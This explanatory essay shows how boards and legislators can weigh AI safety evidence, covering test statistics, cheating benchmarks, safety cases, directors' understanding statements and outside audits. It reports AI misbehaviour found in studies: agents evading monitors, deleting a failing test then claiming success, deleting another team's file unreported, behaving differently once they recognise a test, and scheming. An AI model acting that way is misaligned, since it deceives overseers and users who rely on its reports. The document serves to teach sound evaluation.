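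The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are, and the vendor's test may have used a very different mix from the one the buyer gets. If the test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99% of its flags would have been correct, and the vendor could truthfully report that figure. A buyer needs the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of the share of its own requests that are harmful. The vendor is unlikely to have that estimate.

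### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations all assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Test writers usually have to guess what customers will do, and may guess wrongly in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the test results alone would have made them look less safe than they were in use.

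Some researchers measure misbehaviour in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors and of overstating success, each in around 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a software test that it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. Figures like these avoid the problem of artificial tests, but a buyer gets them only after other people have used the product.

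#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. The study measured how well models recognise a test when asked, so it does not show that they behave differently because of it.

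Other studies looked at behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 models that anyone can download, varying only the framing. On average the models complied 18.0% of the time. Compliance fell to 13.2% when a note said a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when a note said the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. A simple keyword count missed nearly all of these differences, which the researchers saw only when they had another AI model judge the answers.

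A much smaller experiment suggests that the newest models may be even more sensitive. peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that adding one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison, and called the findings very tentative.

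The evidence doesn't support a board marking down every good result by a fixed amount to allow for this. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it what the test was for improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Li and colleagues point out that models may also behave worse in tests because they detect that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

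Developers do not always report enough for a reader to estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affected the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that, in 43% of the records from an automated audit, signals inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

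#### Testers who do not try hard enough

To support a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, testers have to try hard to get the model to do it. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it includes giving the model good tools, enough time and software that helps it keep track of a long task. OpenAI's playbook cites AISI hacking tests in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. If AISI had stopped at 10 million tokens, a reader could have taken the weaker result as the best the model could do.

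The customer-service agent is a more ordinary example of the same issue. If the vendor's staff tested it by playing polite customers who gave up after one refusal, they did not find out what a determined fraudster could get from it.

#### Changes and omissions

After the tests, the vendor may switch to a newer model, rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to the payment system without changing the product's name. The contrast between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 shows how much a single update can matter. A board can use the contract to require notice of such changes and ask the vendor to run the tests again, but it also has to decide which changes are big enough to require either.

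Selective reporting can make the arithmetic misleading even if every published number is correct. Suppose the agent fails on average once in 200 conversations. A batch of 300 tests then has a 22% chance of showing no failures. If the vendor runs five batches, it has a 72% chance of getting at least one with no failures, which it can then advertise. The vendor may not intend to deceive anyone, since a sales team may simply pick the latest or tidiest result.

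Researchers also leave gaps in the evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Buyers may be unable to fill the gaps themselves. Ho and Martin describe a law school that was about to license an AI tool. The school had its own experts in AI governance, but the licence barred it from any "test or review" of the product.

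### Reading a published comparison

Gray Swan's tracker is good material for practice because it ranks 20 models by one number, the cheating rate. This is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. When the tracker launched in early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

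A reader should first find out what Gray Swan counts as cheating. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. That would worry a company that wants an agent to manage its files, but it is less relevant to whether a customer-service agent will answer honestly about a warranty.

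An average can hide large differences between scenarios. If a model cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, its average rate would be 0.8%. A buyer whose work resembles that one scenario should consider the 20% rate instead of the average. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can check for such differences.

The scores also have margins of error. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% lies just outside that range, but Neon's score has a margin too, so a buyer should not give much weight to the gap between them. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. More runs of the same scenarios would narrow the margins but would not make the 25 scenarios more representative of a given company's work.

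Models can rank differently on another set of tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, but on a benchmark that peralice's group is still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Rankings also depend on the type of harm tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against attacks through hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). For an agent that reads emails from strangers, that ranking may matter more than the one for cheating.

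Cheating rates from different studies may not be comparable, because they may be percentages of different things. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes, the runs that the scoring system had marked as successful. He contrasts this with an earlier US government audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a hacking benchmark. Those logs would normally include failed runs too, so the two percentages have different denominators. The two audits also used different methods and examined different models. AISI counts all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, and found them in every model it checked.

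Gray Swan avoids some of these problems by using the same scenarios and definition for every model. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. A storage-management task might be a fair test of one agent but meaningless for another that would never have access to files.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. These arrangements are no reason to dismiss results with gaps this wide. A buyer could reasonably use the results to avoid the worst-performing models, but not to promise customers that an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat in only 0.8% of cases.

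### Is it worth learning to read tests this limited?

Regulators want assurance that advanced models will almost never cause a disaster, and no current test can give it. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in ten million, testers would need about 30 million independent, realistic tests in which the harm never occurred. Even that would not be enough if the model behaved differently because it had detected the test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings. OpenAI's playbook gives detailed advice on testing capabilities and safeguards but leaves open how outsiders should evaluate whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

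A sceptic could add that learning a little statistics may make directors overconfident. Someone who has just worked out that the failure rate is below 1% may forget that the figure depends on the 300 conversations being realistic. Only trials of teaching can settle whether people who learn these ideas use them well.

The best reply is that a board that knows a claim lacks support can do something other than believe the vendor or refuse the product. It might let the agent handle 1,000 real conversations, with staff approving every refund. If the agent's failure rate were at the 1% ceiling, the company should expect about ten failures, most of which staff could correct. The board would also have a record from its own customers, which is better evidence than another 300 conversations written by the vendor. Such a trial works when failures are small and reversible, but it would be reckless to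 use one to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Salaudeen and colleagues propose requiring developers to state, before deployment in critical uses such as healthcare, which capability claims their evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims. This would make overclaiming easier to spot and harder to excuse, though it wouldn't by itself produce better tests.

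Decision makers can also be too demanding about evidence. An unsupported claim may still be true, and a system that hasn't been proven dangerous may still be unsafe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies' selective disclosure biases the evidence, and that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can make it harder to gather the information needed to govern well. A legislator who has learned to find fault with every study could use that skill to delay action indefinitely. Ulurmak and Kurban, who surveyed 373 studies, take the more moderate view that benchmark scores are still useful evidence if readers consider what the tests measure, how the testers ran them and whether the answers had leaked.

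A board considering the customer-service agent could begin with these questions:

- What did you count as a failure, and which situations did you leave out? Content validity explains why a perfect score on the wrong cases is worth little.
- How many separate situations did you test, and how many failures were there? The answer gives a ceiling on the failure rate, and ten rewordings of one conversation may count as only one test.
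- Is this the risk for one attempt or for many? Small risks build up when an attacker can try again.
- How many of the filter's alarms would be correct on our own traffic? That depends on how common harmful requests are.
- How hard did the testers try to make the agent fail, and did they check whether it recognised the test? Weak elicitation and test awareness can both make a system look safer than it is.
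- What has changed since the tests? A result belongs to one version, with particular tools and safeguards.
- What other tests did you run, and may we run our own? One clean batch means much less if there were four others.

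## The view that they should show they understand the particular decision

A board could ask the vendor all those questions, get good answers, and still approve something that none of its directors understood. The British military did much the same with an aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had recently declared the plane safe in a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the people responsible had signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. They had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the plane. Very few people at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed.

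A good safety case used to be fair evidence that at least its authors understood the system, since it was hard to write one without working out how the system could fail. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) worries that this is no longer true, because engineers are under pressure to work faster and AI tools can now write arguments that read well even if nobody has thought them through. He borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programming, where AI can help people build increasingly capable software that they understand too little to repair. Readers may not notice the problem, because people tend to believe they understand how something works until asked to explain it step by step. Bloomfield acknowledges that applying the idea of epistemic debt to safety cases is still conjecture, since the evidence for it comes from programming.

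In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that whoever approves an AI system should write down what they understand about that decision, take tests on it, and record what they do not understand.

### How engineers build a safety case

The method starts from a safety case, which engineers usually build out of claims, arguments and evidence, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. For the customer-service agent, the main claim might be that it will give an unauthorised refund in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. This would rest on smaller claims, for example that the test conversations resemble real ones and that staff approve every large refund. The evidence might include test logs and staffing records. The argument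 is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims, such as why a result from invented conversations should hold for real customers.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the reasoning. For example, the staff who approve refunds may have so many to get through that they approve them all. The authors have to answer the defeater, change the system, or admit that the doubt remains. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which sets out the approach that Barrett and colleagues use, also recommends writing a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false.

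This works better for an aircraft than for an AI model. Aircraft engineers write a specification and then check that the plane meets it, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. Lee and colleagues add that companies often build products on another company's model, and that model may change without their consent. A safety case for an AI product therefore needs to specify which version it covers and when its argument expires.

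### What the experts write

In Barrett and colleagues' approach, the experts write an Understanding Basis, which consists of the safety case and a justification for thinking that the case gives enough understanding for this decision. The decision maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement.

For the first document, the experts check that the parts of the case fit together. For example, a case that relies on staff to approve refunds conflicts with a budget that cuts those staff. They also check that the evidence supports the claims. Then they list the argument's simplifications and ask whether each is close enough to the truth for the decision. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls a useful simplification of this kind a felicitous falsehood. Treating 300 test conversations as independent might be one, but not if most are rewordings of a few.

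Next, the experts compare the case with outside sources and explain any surprises. A case with no unresolved problems also deserves suspicion, because it may leave out awkward facts or define the system so narrowly that those facts seem irrelevant.

### What the director has to show

In her statement, a director claims that she understands enough to make this particular decision. She has to support that claim for four things, which Barrett and colleagues call objects of understanding. One is the safety justification, which is the argument and evidence that the agent is safe enough. Another is the system in context, which consists of the agent, its access to customer records and payments, and the people who use and supervise it. She also has to understand the decision itself, including its purpose and what happens if it is wrong.

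The remaining object is the choice of frame, meaning why the board is making this decision and not a different one. Suppose most customers call because the company's returns policy is confusing. A director could understand the agent perfectly and still answer the wrong question, because rewriting the policy might be cheaper and safer. Barrett and colleagues therefore don't let a director who fails on this object make up for it elsewhere.

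For each object, the director shows that she can do five things with what she knows. Adapted to the customer-service agent, the tests might look like this:

| Capability | A test for the director |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the evidence supports the claim that wrong refunds will be rare |
| Explain | Describe the agent's risks to a call-centre worker, who must then be able to repeat them correctly |
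| Predict | Write down what would happen to the safety argument if half the refund staff left, before an expert gives the answer |
| Challenge | Find an error that an expert has planted in the safety case |
| Revise | Say what new evidence would turn approval into refusal, or refusal into approval |

No director could do all this for every technical detail, and the method does not require it. The director labels a part of her statement "direct grasp" if she can reconstruct and defend it herself. She labels it "warranted deference" if she cannot, but knows what it contributes to the case and can say why she trusts the people who produced it, perhaps on grounds like Goldman's. A director who defers to a statistician about the failure rate should still be able to say what the company would have to do if the statistician were wrong.

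She also keeps a register of what she does not understand. For each gap, she records how much she grasps (nothing, only the item's role, part of it or all of it) and whether her decision depends on it. If the decision does not depend on the gap, she can note it and carry on. If it does, she has to close the gap, justify deferring to someone, or not decide. One director's register for the customer-service agent might contain these entries:

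| What she does not understand | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the language model inside the agent produces its sentences | Its role only | No, because the board is judging what the agent does | She notes the gap and carries on |
| Whether the link to the payment system is secure | Its role only | Yes | She defers to the company's head of security, who tested the link and can explain how |
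| What the vendor counted as a "critical failure" | Nothing | Yes | She does not approve |

The last gap should stop the purchase for now. If the vendor counted only crashes and abusive language, 300 clean tests are no evidence about refunds or leaked records. The director can't defer to the three outside reviewers, because they may have accepted the vendor's definition without asking what it was. The vendor may be able to supply the definition in one email. If it leaves out refunds, somebody has to run new tests.

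Finally, she records any sense that something is wrong, even if she cannot say what, and someone then looks for the cause. In the researchers' trial, one person playing the decision maker wrote that the argument looked so complete that this was a reason to be wary.

### Two trials

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company called RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wanted an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the case for 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and from Bloomfield. They took turns playing the experts who write the case and the person who decides.

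The team began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the underlying model, but soon found that RobotCorp could not rely on it. DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, with Google's own oversight. It also covered only severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team narrowed the use to product development, added controls, and eventually changed the decision so that RobotCorp would decide only whether to keep paying for safety work and leave deployment for later.

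Barrett and colleagues consider these changes their main finding, because trying to justify their understanding led them to a better system and a more sensible decision. That is plausible, but no second team did an ordinary safety review for comparison, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method. Barrett and colleagues also had no evidence yet that the new controls would work.

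In the registers, one player admitted having no idea how the team had arrived at the 1 in 10,000 target in the safety case's main claim, although the decision depended on it. The team's list of defeaters shows that nobody had derived the number, so the gap was in the safety case and not just in the player's understanding. In all, the registers contain six gaps that mattered to the decision and that nobody had closed or justified deferring on.

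The team also wrote 33 tests of personal understanding. In one, the decision maker predicts the effects of six changes that an expert has kept secret, and passes if five answers are correct or well reasoned. Nobody took the tests, so the trial shows that people can write them for a complicated decision. It leaves open whether real executives would take them, and whether those who passed would understand more, or decide better, than those who failed.

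For a harder case, the team turned to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would wipe out humanity, and call for a treaty to stop its development. The team sketched an Understanding Basis and found the choice of frame especially useful, because the book's framing leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing weaker systems. They ran out of time before writing a personal statement for a head of government. They noted that deference is harder to justify here because superintelligent AI does not exist, so nobody has experience with it.

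### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), published in April, had already examined the DeepMind safety case in detail. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

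The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but they otherwise worked from published material. Each first read the case alone, so that nobody would sway the others. They then checked the scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three countercases. They deliberately tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' natural wish to show that it was.

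Readers need no technical knowledge to understand some of the gaps the reviewers found. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition. It had not said whether the "AI model" included the tools and memory that a working product would have, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It had listed doubts about its own argument but had not estimated the resulting risk or explained why that risk was acceptable.

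Other gaps took expertise to find. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims about the model's performance on those tests, but only weakly supported broader claims about what it could do in real use. They also challenged the theory that severe harm would require great skill at concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything.

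Between them, the team members knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, but some had not worked on safety cases before. The more experienced members spotted more problems on the first reading. A director could have asked what "severe harm" meant, but she would have needed help to judge how well the tests supported the conclusion.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and called it unusually explicit about its reasoning. They thought its gaps reflected the state of the whole field, and they had no internal documents that might have filled some of those gaps. Barrett and Bloomfield contributed to both the review and the proposed method, so the two papers are not independent evidence that this approach works.

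### Do safety cases make people look for good news?

People who write a safety case are trying to show that something is safe, and people with a conclusion in mind tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this confirmation bias a central criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias. Supporters of safety cases accept much of this. Bloomfield and Rushby call the bias a natural concern and observe that outside reviewers, who could correct it, usually get involved near the end of the process.

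Leveson would make developers follow a set procedure. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that this avoids the bias because developers no longer choose what to show the regulator. But somebody has to know which procedure makes a system safe, and there is no settled answer for advanced AI. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety-case rules, prefers a strong regulator that challenges what companies submit. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he also points out that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

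Another option is to have someone argue the opposing case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares the developer to the defence in a trial, whose bias does less damage if a prosecutor argues the opposite. Haddon-Cave wanted authors to start from a different question. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate the equipment help write them. He still considers them invaluable when people use them properly.

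It is hard to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, but Wilkinson objects that she gave no source. He cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how companies identify and control hazards, though some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, found little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve, and even less on whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues are therefore adding an untried test to a method whose benefits are uncertain.

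Their test could reduce the bias, because a director who has to find a planted error has to read the case critically. But in some of the draft tests the decision maker marks her own answers, and in others the project group marks them by consensus. A director who wants the product will probably pass if the colleagues marking her answers want it too.

### Could a busy director do this?

She could not do all of it. One of the 33 tests is a 90-minute search for new defeaters without help from AI, and another includes 15 minutes of questioning by a colleague. A single round of comments in the outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor within 25 days. Barrett and colleagues reply that their method can save effort because a team can stop developing an argument once it meets a serious objection. That would have helped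 the DeepMind reviewers, who say that with closer contact they might have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

For a purchase like the customer-service agent, a much smaller version seems realistic. Each director could write a page in her own words, predict the effects of two or three changes she hasn't seen before, and fill in the register. This might take an hour or two, though nobody has tried it. The register is probably the best place to start, since it takes the least time and, in the RobotCorp case, drew attention to a target that nobody had derived.

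Directors could also rehearse, or have an assistant or an AI model write a convincing page that they don't understand. Secret changes and planted errors are harder to prepare for, at least until consultants have seen enough of them to coach directors. Haddon-Cave found military safety cases that consultants had produced purely for compliance, some written by the firms' secretaries, and personal statements could also be produced that way if a regulator made them compulsory. A director who admits that she does not understand something also takes a risk, because a court or a journalist may later read the register. Unless the board treats such admissions as normal, she has a reason to leave out the worst gaps in her understanding.

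Even an honest director will defer on most technical questions, and the people she trusts may be deferring too. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could show that the chain is sound. When a company buys an AI system, the chain usually extends to the vendor, which pays the people who know the most about the product. The director can write down that she trusts them, but she will struggle to give a good reason unless someone outside the vendor has examined the product.

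## The view that independent checking should replace personal judgement

People who want independent checking to replace personal judgement think a director should not have to work out what 300 clean tests prove, and should be able to rely on a competent outsider who has seen the vendor's records. They want an arrangement for AI like the one for company accounts. Investors buy shares without checking the accounts themselves, because an auditor does things like counting the stock in the warehouse and calling the company's bank. Few investors could do an auditor's job, and they don't need to learn it. In the United States, a separate body inspects the auditors of listed companies.

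Independent checking would save a lot of effort. Thousands of companies may buy products built on the same model, and if each trained its own directors to examine it, they would all repeat the same work, mostly badly and without access to the developer's confidential records. A single thorough examination could serve all of them and use evidence that the developer is right to keep secret.

### Informed votes from ordinary reasoners

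Legislators vote on far more subjects than anyone could study, so they are a useful test of whether institutions can make up for what individuals don't know. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (*Political Behavior*, 2025) compared legislators with a large sample of the public on how much they knew about how policy proposals would affect public finances, how much they learned from expert research on those proposals, and how far their opinions of the proposals reflected the consequences.

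Legislators did about as well as the public on all three. Their beliefs about fiscal effects were inaccurate and biased, but after they received expert information, those beliefs became more accurate and more closely related to the positions they took. They did not reason better than other people. Yet when they voted on bills, they appeared to rely on accurate beliefs. The study attributes this to legislative institutions and processes, because the legislators had no special expertise or talent for learning that could explain it.

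That finding supports the case for good institutions, but "process" includes committee hearings, staff work and official cost estimates, and a legislature can't tell from the finding which of these to copy for AI. Fiscal questions are also easier, because budget analysts have established methods for estimating what a bill will cost, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model is inclined to deceive people.

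Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomly assigned US congressional offices either to a programme that put them in touch with researchers on child and family policy or to a control group. They also assigned the researchers at random. Afterwards, offices in the programme valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. The trial shows that contact with experts changes how lawmakers work, but not whether it improves their decisions, because a bad bill can also cite research. The programme also had no product to sell, unlike many people who offer to brief legislators on AI.

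### What an AI auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for applying the accounting model to the most advanced AI developers. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on secure access to non-public information. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that could be hired to do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well but would also benefit if the plan succeeded.

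Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or leaks of models and data, and harms that arise from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence. Depending on how much confidence they needed, they could interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power and the company's records of safety decisions.

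The plan covers the whole company because an auditor can judge one product correctly and still misjudge the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. An auditor might examine a company's well-behaved public chatbot and never see a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The company might change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately might be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. Or the public product might be secure while the model itself sits on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal it and run it without safeguards.

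All of these problems could arise with the customer-service agent. A favourable audit of its language model would not cover the vendor's instructions, the link to the payment system or the staff who approve refunds.

Because audits differ so much in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader could conclude from a favourable result |
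|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Spends a few weeks on one system, testing several versions and seeing a limited amount of non-public information | The claims about that system held up, provided that the company gave the auditor honest information |
| AAL-2 | Spends months on one or more systems and on the company's wider practices, relying less on its statements | The company's practices also held up, but the auditor could still have missed deliberate deception |
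| AAL-3 | Examines more of the company in greater depth and takes less for granted | Subtle errors would probably have come to light, and the auditor also considered whether the company was being deceptive |
| AAL-4 | Examines the company thoroughly enough to test whether it is deceiving the auditor | No deception large enough to matter took place |

A level measures how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in existing practice. They recommended it as a starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They did not think anyone could yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. So for now, a decision maker who relies on an audit is also trusting that the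 developer did not lie to the auditor.

Audit reports would state the assumptions behind their conclusions and would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would keep companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A non-profit body would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The comparison with company accounts depends on these safeguards, most of which do not exist yet. Investors can trust an auditor they have never heard of partly because auditors face punishment for careless work.

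### Assessors inside the companies

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Previously, these evaluators mainly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about whether the company's monitors cover everything its models do internally.

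In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that they can publish their findings without an Anthropic veto.

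OpenAI followed on November 16 with four agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ by assessor, but all are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and from its use of AI in research | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot block a report but can redact non-public information |
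| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | Models and records from that run | METR can publish, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
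| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers who work alongside OpenAI's | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

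Goodfire works more like a specialist contractor than an auditor, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz also passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it isn't evidence that a sceptical outsider has checked them.

#### Access

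Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get access to anything beyond the original list. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Critics thought the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might discourage employees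 with complaints about their managers. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule keeps unverified claims out of the reports, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only its staff can supply.

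#### Redaction and delay

OpenAI has relaxed its control over what assessors can publish. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the redactions and the ban on results from internal-only models. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some directors will see evidence that customers and legislators will not.

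*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first results from inside Anthropic, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

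Independent reviews can also come too late to inform a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. OpenAI's agreements allow it to request further delay before an assessor publishes. Some delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but a buyer who has to decide this month may not be able to wait.

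#### Who pays

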